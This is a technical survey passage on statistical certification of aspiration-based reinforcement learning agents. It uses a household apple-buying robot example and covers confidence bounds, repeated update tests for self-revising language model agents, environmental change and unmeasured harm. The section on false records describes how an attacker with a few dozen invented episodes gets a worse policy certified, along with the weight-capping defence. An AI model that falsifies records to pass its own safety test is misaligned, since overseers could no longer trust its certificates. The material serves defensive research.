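The rarest state-action pair determines how long data collection takes. Dima and colleagues suggest that an agent with an imperfect model could explore by using its freedom to choose among candidate actions. It would gather more data on neglected actions while still aiming at its target, but its accuracy in the meantime would depend on the values it already has.

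More data doesn't help if the learned values can't satisfy the equations. A neural network may be unable to represent the right values. In a large environment, most state-action pairs also never recur, so the household can't average repeated measurements for each pair. Dumas's networks would probably have failed the test, because their values were still too low after 100,000 training steps, and values that far off can't have only small violations.

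### Planning with every plausible model

An agent can learn the transition probabilities and track their uncertainty instead of testing learned values. An interval Markov decision process gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. If the ranges are confidence intervals that all hold at once with probability 1 − δ, then with that probability the true environment is one of the models they allow. Robust planning then calculates a policy's lowest and highest expected return across these models.

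Suppose the household has records of 900 bus trips, and the bus arrived in time on 600 of them. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of arrival between 0.62 and 0.71. A robot that takes the bus and aims for 3.75 apples at the market therefore averages between 2.33 and 2.67 apples. The lower end of the bus's feasibility interval is between 1.86 and 2.14 apples and the upper end between 3.73 and 4.27, so all targets from 2.14 to 3.73 are feasible by bus if the probability of arrival is within its bounds.

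Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, show how loose such intervals can become in larger environments, and how to tighten them. In one of their examples, a Mars rover receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a command gets through depends on the rover's position, but always has the form

v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are known for each position and θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of the channels. A confidence interval at one position therefore restricts the reliabilities, which in turn restricts the probabilities at every other position. Unlike Engelen and colleagues' pooling, this method can also combine records of events whose probabilities differ but depend on the same unknowns.

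Schnitzer and colleagues simulated 100,000 episodes with random actions in each environment and calculated bounds at a confidence level of 99.9%. The policy was the one that is optimal in the true environment. The first column uses pooled intervals alone, and the second also uses the known formulas:

| Environment | States | Intervals alone | With known formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, probability of success | 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 |
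| Aircraft, probability of success | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.92 | 0.754 to 0.85 |
| Betting game, expected return | 93,825 | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |

The rover calculation took about 38 minutes. These bounds are two-sided, as a target requires, and they cover environments far larger than any in which the SatisfIA team has tested its algorithms. But the formulas have to be correct, and each environment in the table had at most six unknown quantities. Unlike Algorithm 1, the method offers a partial check on the formulas. If they are correct, the probability that no values of the unknowns fit all the intervals is at most δ, so finding that no values fit is evidence that the formulas are wrong.

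An aspiration-based agent could use the same set of plausible models. It would plan with one of them and, for each state-action pair, calculate the largest violation under any model in the set. It could then add up these violations along the worst course of the episode. The sum bounds the miss and is at most H times the largest single violation. This combination follows from the derivation above, but none of the papers discussed here has tested it.

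### Collecting data until the answer is precise enough

Statistical model checking is a branch of software verification that estimates such quantities by simulating a system. Its model-based algorithms estimate every transition probability, but Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, call the statistics behind the leading ones "quite naive". Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, identify a more serious problem with how most earlier algorithms decide when to stop. These algorithms collect data, compute confidence intervals, and repeat until the answer is precise enough, using the full δ in every round. But an interval that is valid for a sample size fixed in advance can fail when the stopping time depends on the data. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, if standard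 intervals are computed endlessly, the probability that all of them contain the true value can be zero, so most of the earlier correctness proofs are invalid.

They replace the intervals with confidence sequences, like those for off-policy evaluation. For each state-action pair, their best method, ValueTest, finds the lowest and highest values of the sum in the Bellman equation across all distributions over the next states not yet ruled out by the data, without estimating individual probabilities. The test of an aspiration-based agent's learned values has to bound the same sum. The guarantee covers all possible value functions at once, so the household could learn L̂ and Ĥ from the same records it uses to test them. However, the household has to know which next states are possible after each action.

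Kueffner and colleagues tested 20 methods of finding the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal, which is the upper end of a feasibility interval. The models had between 62 and 345,120 states. On average, ValueTest needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while the only earlier method they consider sound needed 50 times as many. On a model with 613 states and 1,545 state-action pairs, ValueTest determined the probability to within 0.2, with 90% confidence, from about 317,000 samples, or about 200 per pair.

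The worked example above has a stricter tolerance, 5% of the range instead of 20%, which would multiply this number by about 16, to roughly 3,300, still far below 900,000. The comparison is rough, because the algorithm only has to determine one value in the initial state and can concentrate its samples on the actions that matter for it. An aspiration-based agent needs accurate values in every state its choice of candidates might lead to. Still, the gap suggests that much of the 900,000 comes from the worst-case calculation and not from the task.

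### Aiming at targets in an uncertain model

Both of these methods evaluate policies that maximize something. *Policy Synthesis for Interval MDPs via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions* (Monir and Soudjani, 2026) comes closer to the aspiration-based approach. The user sets target values for several expected returns, and the algorithm looks for a policy that brings the returns into a set around those targets, wherever the true transition probabilities lie within their allowed intervals.

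The algorithm treats the gap between the current values and the targets as a moving point. In each round of planning, it switches to the policy that brings this point closest to the target, as measured by a function that must decrease until the point enters a certain region, which it must then be unable to leave. One part of the program proposes a function and region, and another searches for a counterexample, which the first part takes into account in its next proposal. For a recycling robot with two states, finding a suitable function and region took five rounds.

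The user can't choose the size of the region in advance, because uncertainty in the model limits how small it can be. The method takes the intervals as given, so it provides a statistical guarantee only if they come from data. Its main limitation is the size of the models it can handle. It considers every rule that assigns one action to each state, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of such rules. Two actions and ten states already give 1,024 rules. Among the case studies, the recycling robot has two states and another has three.

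### Learning a mixture of policies

Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, address the same kind of goal as Dima and colleagues without a model. The user specifies a convex set, and the algorithm, ApproPO, looks for a policy whose expected returns lie in it. It turns this into a series of ordinary reinforcement learning tasks:

1. Choose a direction in the space of expected returns. The first choice is arbitrary, and later ones point from the set towards the returns that the policies have produced so far.
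2. Train a policy with a reward for moving in the opposite direction.
3. Run this policy to estimate its expected returns, and adjust the direction.
4. After T rounds, return a mixture of all T policies. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one of them at random and follows it to the end.

If the set is reachable and is a cone, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of each of its points, the distance between the mixture's expected returns and the set is at most

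(R + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁,

where R is the largest possible size of the return, ε₀ is how far each trained policy may fall short of the best one for its reward, and ε₁ is the error in estimating its returns. A similar bound holds for any bounded convex set. To reduce the first term to ε, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² learning passes. With returns of up to 20 and a permitted error of 1, that is at least 400, and each pass is a complete reinforcement learning task.

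The other two terms don't shrink with more passes. Running each policy for longer reduces ε₁, but ε₀ is usually unknown for a neural network. The theorem therefore replaces the assumption of a correct model with an assumption about training quality.

The algorithm can need much less computation than the bound suggests, because a policy only has to be good enough for its reward, not optimal, and because ApproPO stores earlier policies and reuses them when they suit a new direction. Miryoosefi and colleagues tested it with neural network policies of 8,704 parameters on a small grid, where a rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks. ApproPO kept the probability of hitting a rock to at most 0.2 and the return above a required minimum after about 8,000 steps, averaged over 25 runs. It could also make the rover spread its visits more evenly over part of the grid, which an existing method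 for constrained reinforcement learning could not enforce.

For a single quantity, however, the mixture can bring back the coin toss between a maximizer and a minimizer that Algorithm 1 avoids. The rewards can only favour more apples or fewer, so training the best policy for each reward produces those two extremes. Accepting policies that are merely good enough makes the extremes milder, but the theorem doesn't rule them out.

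Dima and colleagues note that their method might need far fewer learning passes if, as they conjecture, the number grows only in proportion to d. But each pass must produce accurate values for every state and action the agent might encounter, whereas ApproPO only needs each policy's average return from the start of the episode. The household can also test the finished mixture by running it. In the 20-step example, 738 episodes would bound its average to within 1 without any assumption about ε₀, but the robot would still have no target to follow after leaving home.

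## Can one certificate cover many targets and many updates?

Testing a finished mixture tells the household only that mixture's average. If the household wants four apples next week instead of 2.5, it needs a new mixture and a new test. Other agents may change targets far more often. Dima and colleagues point out that in a complex task, a higher level of the system could choose subtasks and pass each one down as an aspiration. Learning causes the same problem even when the target is fixed, because every update produces an untested policy.

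### One test for every target

An agent can reach any feasible target by randomly choosing one of a few reference policies at the start of an episode and following it to the end. A certificate for the reference policies therefore extends to all their mixtures. This result has a short proof but is not a published theorem.

With d measured quantities, take d + 1 reference policies. Let μᵢ be the true expected return of policy i and mᵢ its estimate, and suppose that with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within ε of the true value. For a target e, choose probabilities pᵢ for which the estimates average to e. The mixture's expected return then differs from the target by

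Σ pᵢ · μᵢ − e = Σ pᵢ · (μᵢ − mᵢ).

No single error is larger than ε and the probabilities add up to 1, so the mixture misses its target by at most ε. With several quantities, the same bound holds for each.

The condition on the estimates doesn't involve the probabilities pᵢ. If the estimates are accurate, the bound holds for every target between them, including targets the household chooses after seeing the data.

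Suppose one reference policy always takes the bus and buys one pack if it arrives, while the other takes the bus and buys two. Their true averages are 2 and 4 apples. The household needs an upper and a lower bound for each policy, and each of these four bounds has an error probability of δ/4. For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the household needs 1,263 trips with each policy by Hoeffding's inequality. If the observed averages are 1.93 and 4.10, the robot aims for 2.5 apples by buying two packs on 26% of days, and for 3.5 apples by buying two packs on 72% of days. Its true averages are then about 2.53 and 3.45.

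The alternative is to run and test a separate policy for each target. To keep the probability of any error at 5%, the household would have to divide δ among the tests:

| Number of targets | Trips with a separate test for each | Trips with two reference policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,063 | 2,526 |
| 5 | 7,630 | 2,526 |
| 20 | 38,520 | 2,526 |
| 100 | 238,900 | 2,526 |

For a single target, testing the mixture itself takes fewer samples. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) makes this point about averages over several groups. Bounding one fixed mixture directly avoids dividing the error probability among the groups, which separate bounds would require.

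Covering more quantities takes more episodes, mainly because it requires more reference policies. Ten quantities, each with a range of six units, require eleven reference policies and about 2,400 episodes per policy, because every episode measures all ten quantities at once. The household can also estimate all the reference policies from the same records of an old policy, using different importance weights for each.

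A disadvantage of the shared certificate is that many targets can be wrong together if the estimates for the reference policies are wrong, which has a 5% chance of happening. A hundred separate tests at δ = 0.05 may instead get a few targets wrong. Even when the shared certificate holds, the errors don't cancel over time. If both estimates are 0.25 too high, the robot brings home 0.25 apples too few on average whatever its target, so a hundred trips leave the household about 25 apples short.

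### Why the reference policies should be moderate

The proof is equally valid if one reference policy stays in and the other always fetches six apples or, in the climate example, if one causes an ice age and the other causes runaway warming.

For two reference policies whose averages differ by g, the variance of the mixture's return is

(average of the two policies' own variances) + p · (1 − p) · g²,

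where p is the probability of drawing the second policy. With a target of 2.5 apples, this gives the variances mentioned earlier: 8.75 for staying in or fetching six apples, where g = 6, and 4.25 for the two bus policies, where g = 2.

The variance covers only the number of apples, but for any harm, even one nobody measures, the expected amount under a mixture is the weighted average of the expected amounts under the reference policies. If neither reference policy breaks something more often than once in a thousand trips, no mixture does. So the household should choose reference policies that it would accept all day, every day.

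In each state, Dima and colleagues' search for reference policies picks the action whose expected returns point closest to a chosen direction. It stops once the policies it has found surround one target. The search doesn't favour mild policies, and the next target may lie outside the region spanned by the policies it found.

Moderate policies cover a smaller range of targets. The two bus policies cover 2 to 4 apples, while the extreme pair covers 0 to 6. To cover a wide range without large jumps, the household can certify several policies with averages in between and mix only the two nearest to each target. Certifying five reference policies would take 1,526 trips each, or 7,630 in total.

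### How errors add up over updates

Each time a learning agent replaces a policy, the new policy needs its own certificate. A hundred certificates with δ = 0.05 permit up to five wrong approvals on average. In the worst case, every candidate falls just outside its limits and passes with probability 5%. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

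The simplest remedy is again a union bound. Dividing δ by a hundred makes each one-sided Hoeffding test need about 2.5 times as many trips. The household also has to know the number of tests in advance.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, remove this requirement. A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, and they replace the proof with a statistical test. The kth test has an error probability of

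δ / [k(k + 1)].

These probabilities are δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on, and their sum never exceeds δ. The tests don't have to be independent, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it, and a failed attempt also uses up its share of δ. By the hundredth test, the permitted error probability is about 0.000005, and Hoeffding's inequality requires about four times as many trips as at 0.05.

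If the household can't collect more data for later tests, the agent gradually stops learning. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, with at most 512 observations per test, the chance of accepting a real but small improvement is 28.7% at an error probability of 0.05. At the tenth test, that chance falls to 4.6%, and even the best possible test would reach only 14.6%. They also prove that if the evidence in any test has a fixed maximum strength, the expected number of updates the agent ever accepts is finite.

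Their experiments suggest that the worst case is rare. In one, a program could adjust a setting for numerical integration over 40 rounds. When it adopted every change that looked better on eight sample tasks, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one change that brought no improvement. A proper test in every round reduced this to zero, whether each test used the full 5% or the shrinking schedule. In a set of synthetic tasks, tests at the full 5% let through a useless change in about 4% of runs, compared with 0.2% or less for the schedule. Nearly all of these changes had no effect, rather than doing harm. The schedule also led to lower final performance. Most bad proposals are evidently not close to the limit, so they rarely pass even a test at the full 5%.

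In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) instead limit the expected share of bad updates among those the agent accepts. Each accepted update relaxes the next test, so the agent can keep learning. They tested their method, TRUST, on language model agents that revise their own prompts and tools. When the agents accepted every revision with a higher validation score, 45.59% of accepted updates made them worse. TRUST reduced this to 2.78%. This limit suits mistakes that the household can undo. If a single bad policy could cause lasting damage, the household needs a limit on the chance of even one wrong approval.

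Wu and colleagues draw the data for each test only after the learner has settled on a candidate, so the data can't have influenced the search for it. But collecting fresh data for every update can be impractical. TRUST draws all its tests from one pool of tasks and requires more evidence when it reuses a task. Its guarantee holds only if this correction is at least as large as the bias from reuse. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) studies medical software that changes often and has only one test dataset. Successive versions are usually similar, so their test results are correlated. The paper's procedures take this correlation into account, which lets them approve substantially more good updates than earlier corrections while still controlling the error rate.

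Another option is to keep the data hidden and tell the learner only whether its candidate passed. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) proves that the amount of data needed then depends mainly on the number of acceptances, because few different sequences of answers are possible. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the household wants estimates within 0.05 over 100 decisions, with at most five acceptances. By the paper's formula, one reused dataset needs about 6,400 items. Fresh data would take about 1,800 items for each decision, or 180,000 in total.

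### Checking a bound after every trip

Even a single policy can involve many tests if the household recalculates its interval after every trip and stops as soon as the result looks good. A confidence sequence allows for this, because its intervals hold at all sample sizes at once.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) builds a simple one by applying Hoeffding's inequality at every sample size and dividing δ among all of them, much as Wu and colleagues divide it among updates. This is wasteful, because the average after 1,001 trips is almost the same as after 1,000, and the two bounds nearly always fail together. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, exploit this overlap. For returns between 0 and 6, one of their formulas gives the interval

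X̄ ± 5.1 · √( [ln ln(2n) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/δ)] / n ).

After 1,000 trips with δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.39 apples. The simple construction, which allots δ/[n(n + 1)] to the nth trip, gives 0.56, and an ordinary Hoeffding interval gives 0.26. Howard and colleagues have sharper versions, one of which is at most twice as wide as the usual approximate interval across five orders of magnitude of sample size.

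Confidence sequences work especially well with reference policies. Whatever the day's target, the robot follows one reference policy for the whole trip, so every trip adds a full observation of that policy. The household can give each policy its own confidence sequence, with δ/2 for each of two policies, and update the mixing probabilities after every trip. The estimates for all targets then improve while the robot is in use. The targets affect how often the robot follows each policy, but the bounds remain valid. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* notes the same for its groups, where earlier results can influence which group to sample next. However, a policy's bounds stop improving when the robot no longer follows it, which would happen to the two-pack policy if the household only ever asked for two apples.

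A confidence sequence covers repeated looks at one policy. When the robot replaces a reference policy, the new one needs its own sequence and its own share of δ.

### Small losses that every test allows

A series of updates can go badly even if every test result is correct. Most tests tolerate a small loss, because otherwise they would reject many useful changes. If each new version only has to be nearly as good as the last one, the tolerated losses add up.

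Medical statisticians call this "bio-creep". In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a developer whose updates each improved one measure of a diagnostic program slightly and worsened another by more. The program initially detected 78.8% of cases. When each update had to be within five percentage points of the last approved version on both measures and better on at least one, the detection rate fell to 71.5% over 200 rounds. When updates had to meet the same standard against the original program, the rate ended at 77.9%.

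Hamm and Zhang analyze this problem for language model systems that revise their own prompts. They divide the system's tasks into categories and score each one. Their rule, TAME, accepts a revision if it raises the average score by a set margin and no category's score is more than a tolerance η below a reference level, called the anchor. The anchor can be the category's score in the current version, its score in the starting version, or its best score so far.

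In one of their examples, a category first improves from 0.50 to 0.80. The next 25 proposed revisions each raise the average score by 0.008 but lower this category by 0.019, just within the tolerance of 0.02. The outcome depends on the anchor:

| Anchor | Revisions accepted out of 25 | Final score in the category | Final average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 25 | 0.325 | 0.650 |
| Starting version | 16 | 0.496 | 0.578 |
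| Best so far | 1 | 0.781 | 0.458 |

Hamm and Zhang prove that when the anchor is the starting version, no category ever falls more than η + 2ε below its starting level, where ε is the largest error in any estimate. The starting estimate may be up to ε too low, the new estimate may be up to ε too high, and the rule allows the new estimate to be up to η below the starting one. The bound doesn't grow with the number of updates because the anchor stays fixed.

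In the main experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, revised a prompt for six categories of arithmetic and geometry problems, with 50 decisions per run. In 13 of 30 runs without an anchor, the score for at least one category fell at some point to more than 0.2 below its starting level. With the starting or best score as the anchor, this happened in none of 30 runs. In all 13 runs with a loss, the average score was above its starting level when the loss appeared. In one run, the average rose from 0.39 to 0.61 while the geometry score fell from 0.29 to 0.08. All 13 losses had disappeared by the final prompt, so testing only that prompt would have missed them.

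The experiment is good evidence for checking every category, but it doesn't show that the anchor has to stay fixed. Using the current version as the anchor also prevented such losses in all 15 runs, probably because each run accepted only about four revisions. The evidence for a fixed anchor comes from the proof and from simulations with 300 decisions per run. When improvements in some categories often harmed others, 20 to 58% of simulated runs lost a category with the current version as the anchor, compared with under 1% with a fixed anchor.

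The protection reduced the average gain in the language model runs from 0.44 to 0.37 with the starting anchor and 0.34 with the best-so-far anchor. These runs used too few test items for the theorems to apply. In simulations that met the theorems' conditions with 100 items per category, only one revision passed in 18,000 runs. With 20,000 items, the starting anchor allowed 77 to 86% of the improvement possible with perfect measurements.

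### What to compare an updated policy with

For an aspiration-based agent, the fixed reference is the original aspiration. Suppose the household approves an update whenever the new average is within 0.5 apples of the previous one. Seven updates could then take the robot from 2.5 apples to six, the most it can bring, even if every test is correct. An improvement test would allow the same drift. If every new policy instead has to pass the test for 2 to 3 apples, the robot's average stays in that range after any number of updates, unless a test gives a wrong answer.

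A target is also a slightly better reference point than a starting score, because the household chooses it and doesn't have to estimate it. If the household accepts policies whose estimated average is within η of the 2.5-apple target, their true average is within η + ε of it. With an estimated starting score, the bound would be η + 2ε.

A fixed anchor can be too lenient when the aim is to improve. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the original program was poor and later versions were much better. Many updates passed the comparison with the original even though they were worse than the version in use. The final detection rate was 74.9%, versus 80.1% when updates were compared with the last approved version. This problem doesn't arise with a target, since the household doesn't want the average to keep rising.

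A reference policy's average can change. If an update moves it from 2 apples to 2.3, the household estimates the new average and adjusts the mixing probabilities. It only has to make sure the policies' averages still span the targets it wants.

But the reference policies also have to remain moderate, and a test of the average can't ensure that. Hamm and Zhang point out that an update could remove one of several safeguards against the same failure without changing any score. Limiting how far each policy may depart from a trusted one gives some protection, but the trusted policy has to stay the same across updates. If each update may make any episode at most twice as likely as under the previous version, a particular kind of accident could become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely after ten updates. If the household instead applies the same limit relative to the original trusted policy, the accident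 can never become more than twice as likely as under that policy.

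## What does the certificate leave uncovered once the agent is in use?

A robot with a correct certificate can still serve a household badly. The bus service may change, an acceptable average may include many bad days, and the robot may do damage that nobody measures. An exact guarantee does not protect the household in these cases either. Certificates have further weaknesses because they depend on records. Somebody may have tampered with the records, the robot may behave differently during a test, and the worst accidents may be too rare to appear in the records.

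### When the environment changes

A confidence bound describes the environment that produced the data. Suppose the household certifies the bus route for an average of 2 to 3 apples while the bus arrives on two days in three, and the service then drops to every second day. The average falls to 1.875 apples, which is so close to the limit of 2 that a t test with δ = 0.05 would need about 750 new trips for an even chance of showing the shortfall. If the household knows how often the bus used to arrive, it can count missed buses instead and have an even chance of noticing the worse service after 25 trips.

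An aspiration-based agent with the old timetable misses its target by the same amount, but it can recover faster if the bus company announces the change. The household enters the new probability and the robot's average returns to 2.5, whereas a certificate based on whole trips would have to be redone with new trips.

No method can bound a future return if the environment may change in any way. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) first considers limiting how much the transition probabilities can change between episodes, but this helps little. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, a total change of 0.01 in the probabilities of each action's outcomes allows the expected return to change by up to 3.8 per episode. After eleven episodes, the permitted change exceeds the whole range of possible returns.

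They therefore assume that each policy's expected return follows a smooth trend, and forecast it:

1. For every past episode, use importance weights to estimate what the candidate would have achieved.
2. Fit a curve through these estimates, for example a sum of sine waves, and extend it to the future episode.
3. Flip the signs of the deviations from the curve at random, fit the curve again, and repeat many times. The spread of the forecasts gives a confidence interval. Statisticians call this a wild bootstrap.
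4. Do the same for the trusted policy, whose future return is also unknown. Switch only if the candidate's lower bound is above the trusted policy's upper bound.

For a target, the household would instead check that the whole forecast interval lies between 2 and 3 apples.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method, SPIN, on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests change with the seasons. They compared it with a similar algorithm whose safety test assumes that nothing changes. The permitted failure rate was 5%:

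| Speed of change | Failures, change ignored | Failures, SPIN | Improvement, change ignored | Improvement, SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Slow | 19.8% | 4.7% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Medium | 15.3% | 6.4% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Fast | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The standard test was most dangerous when the environment changed slowly. Fast change makes the estimates noisy, so the intervals widen and the algorithm usually keeps the trusted policy, while slow change leaves the intervals narrow but centered on the wrong value. SPIN slightly exceeded 5%, which its theorem allows because the intervals reach the stated confidence only as the number of episodes grows without limit. In a stationary environment, SPIN's caution reduces the improvement by about a quarter.

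The method doesn't cover sudden jumps, such as a cancelled bus line. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, by Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), handles some abrupt changes by using repeating patterns. For example, it estimates a policy's return next Sunday by giving weight to records from past Sundays and using a learned model for whatever the day of the week does not explain. The estimate has no confidence bound, and it is biased if Sundays themselves have changed in a way the model misses.

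SPIN also assumes that the agent doesn't cause the change. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that earns 8 for doing a job at walking pace and 10 for running, but running wears out its motors. If each day of running cut all later rewards by 1%, a running robot would earn less than 8 after 23 days. Running would still earn more than walking on any given day, so a method that attributes the decline to outside causes would keep recommending it. The paper's method estimates how a policy's return would have changed if the robot had followed that policy all along. It assumes that the rule governing the changes stays fixed, and its estimates are reliable only with enough data.

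If the household can put an upper limit on the size of a change in advance, it can keep a proper certificate. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum et al., 2021) assumes that the share of episodes with a return at or below any given level changes by at most ε. For returns between 0 and 6 apples, the average can then move by at most 6ε. With ε = 0.05 this is 0.3 apples, so to guarantee an average between 2 and 3 under the new conditions, the household would have to certify one between 2.3 and 2.7 under the old ones. The worse bus service is a larger change than ε = 0.05 allows, because it raises the share of days without apples from 1/3 to 1/2.

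Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a Seldonian method by Giguere and colleagues for a population whose makeup will change. The user supplies each group's new proportion, or a range for it, and the safety test computes its bound for the new population.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that some changes in use are harder to correct for than others. It studied programs that answer only when they are confident enough, with a certified precision of 90%. In one experiment, requests that the program was not built for rose to 30% of traffic, and precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the data with the correct proportions raised precision to 93.5%, but the program then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the right answers to the same requests changed instead, reweighting could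 not help, because the requests looked no different. Fresh data restored the precision after a 5% change of this kind, but the program then gave only about half as many answers. After a 10% change, the recalibrated program answered nothing. Even after 2,000 checks, monitoring detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time.

### When the average hides the outcomes

Both kinds of guarantee described so far are mostly about averages. Suppose a robot can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and has a target of one apple in total. Algorithm 1 always buys exactly one, because it carries the full target over to the second day if it buys nothing on the first. A variant that rescales the target when it chooses an action, as well as afterwards, buys an apple with probability 1/2 each day, so it ends up with 0, 1 or 2 apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Both versions meet the target exactly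 on average, so testing the average cannot distinguish them.

*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* offers a way to bound the whole distribution of returns. The chance F(v) that the candidate brings home at most v apples is itself an expected value, so importance weighting works as usual:

F(v) = average of w · [1 if G ≤ v, otherwise 0],

where w is the weight and G the return. In the earlier reweighting example, days without a bus have probability 1/6 and weight 2, so F(0) = 1/3. Bus days with one pack add 3/6, so F(3) = 5/6.

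The method computes lower and upper bounds on F at several levels, with error probabilities that add up to δ. Since F can't fall as v rises, these bounds form a band around the whole curve. The method then bounds any other measure by finding the distributions inside the band that minimize and maximize it. All these bounds hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, because they can fail only if the band does.

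Suppose the household runs the bus policy itself for 300 trips, and the observed shares happen to match the true probabilities. No weights are needed, so it can use the inequality behind Anderson's bound, which puts every share within 0.078 with 95% confidence. The household also knows that the robot always returns with 0, 3 or 6 apples. The bounds are then:

| Measure | True value | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
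| Chance of coming home with nothing | 0.33 | 0.25 to 0.41 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.03 to 2.97 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |
| Variance | 4.25 | 2.8 to 5.7 |
| Average over the worst half of days | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The last row is a tail average, also known as conditional value at risk. A household that can't go long without apples may care more about this than about the overall average, and can add a limit on the tail average to the safety test.

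Chandak and colleagues tested their bounds on three simulated tasks, including insulin dosing, using only records from other policies. For the average, the bounds were competitive with the capped bound designed for it. For the variance, they often needed a tenth as much data as an earlier specialized method. Variances and tail averages took more data than medians because they depend on rare, extreme returns. The method also has the weaknesses of importance weighting.

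Exact methods can do part of this too. The algorithm of Dima and colleagues accepts limits on the probability of an event, so an operator with a correct model could require that the robot return with no apples on at most 35% of days. This would also guarantee a median of at least three apples. A tail average doesn't fit this form directly because it isn't the expected value of a quantity measured in each episode.

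An average over all situations can also be acceptable when the average in one of them, such as trips on Sundays, is bad. The household can certify each kind of day separately, but it will need far more trips. Priye and colleagues calculate how many examples are needed to certify that a program's error rate is at most 10%. If the true rate is 5%, 179 examples give an 80% chance of certifying it. With fifty groups, each group needs 450 examples. If the true rate in each group is 9% instead, each needs 13,407. The number of examples needed per group therefore depends much more on how close each group is to its limit than on how many groups there are.

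### Harm that nobody measures

Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not solve the problem of undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. A robot that meets its target by pushing other customers aside passes every test that only counts apples. Algorithm 1 would also allow this behaviour, even with a correct model, if the household never specified how the robot should treat other customers.

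A quantity that the constraint doesn't cover can get better or worse depending on the starting policy. In the main insulin experiment, limiting low blood sugar led to slightly more high blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment with a wider and worse range of initial settings, which caused both problems. The new policies then reduced both, although the constraint still covered only low blood sugar. Improving a poor policy on one measure often improves it on others, but near the best achievable policy there is usually a trade-off. An experiment that starts from a bad policy may therefore make a constraint look more complete than it is.

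If the household later discovers a new kind of harm, such as pushing, it may be able to score its old trip records for it, provided that someone filmed the trips, and test the policy again with a new constraint. An aspiration-based agent would need a model that predicts when pushing occurs. Neither approach can address harm that leaves no trace in the data.

### False records

The proofs behind certificates assume that the recorded episodes happened. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) ask how many false records it takes to get a bad policy approved. Their attacker knows the safety test and the candidate policy, and adds invented episodes with the largest possible importance weight and return. Broken sensors or misread notes could have a similar effect by accident, but they would rarely be as damaging.

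They tried this on a small grid world and on simulated insulin dosing, with 1,500 genuine episodes and a candidate policy that was worse than the old one in both. With ordinary importance weights and Hoeffding's inequality, 49 false episodes were enough to get the candidate certified, while one was enough with self-normalized weights.

The formula for Hoeffding's bound explains the first number. If b is the largest possible weight and returns lie between 0 and 1, the margin is b · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), while each false episode raises the average by about b/n. The false episodes therefore outweigh the margin when their number exceeds

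√( n · ln(1/δ) / 2 ).

For δ = 0.05 and n = 1,549, including the false episodes, the formula gives 48.2. b cancels out, so the same number of false episodes sufficed in both tasks. The attacker needs a smaller share of the records in a larger dataset, 3.2% here but only about 0.3% with a hundred times as many records.

With self-normalized weights, a record's influence is its share of the total weight, so a single record with an enormous weight can have most of the influence. The bound from ordinary weights withstood more false records, but only because it was so far below any possible return that it would have rejected good policies too, so this isn't a reason to prefer ordinary weights.

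Ozisik and Thomas propose a defence, Panacea, that caps the weights. The user states how many false records there could be and how far those records may raise the bound, and the algorithm calculates the cap. For 49 false records, a permitted rise of 0.1 and ordinary weights, the cap is about 3. At this setting, the attack failed in both tasks even with about 150 false records. With self-normalized weights and a permitted rise of 0.01, it took 65 false records instead of one to corrupt the insulin test. A lower cap discards more genuine evidence, so the algorithm keeps the old policy more often. The protection holds only if the user doesn't underestimate the number of false records, which is hard to know.

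The household can avoid large weights by testing the candidate on trips the candidate itself makes. Every trip then counts equally, and one false record among a thousand shifts the average by at most 0.006 apples. Exact guarantees are immune to false records only if the model isn't estimated from such records. For example, if the household estimates the bus's reliability from 20 trips, one false entry changes the estimate by about five percentage points.

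### Behaviour that differs under test

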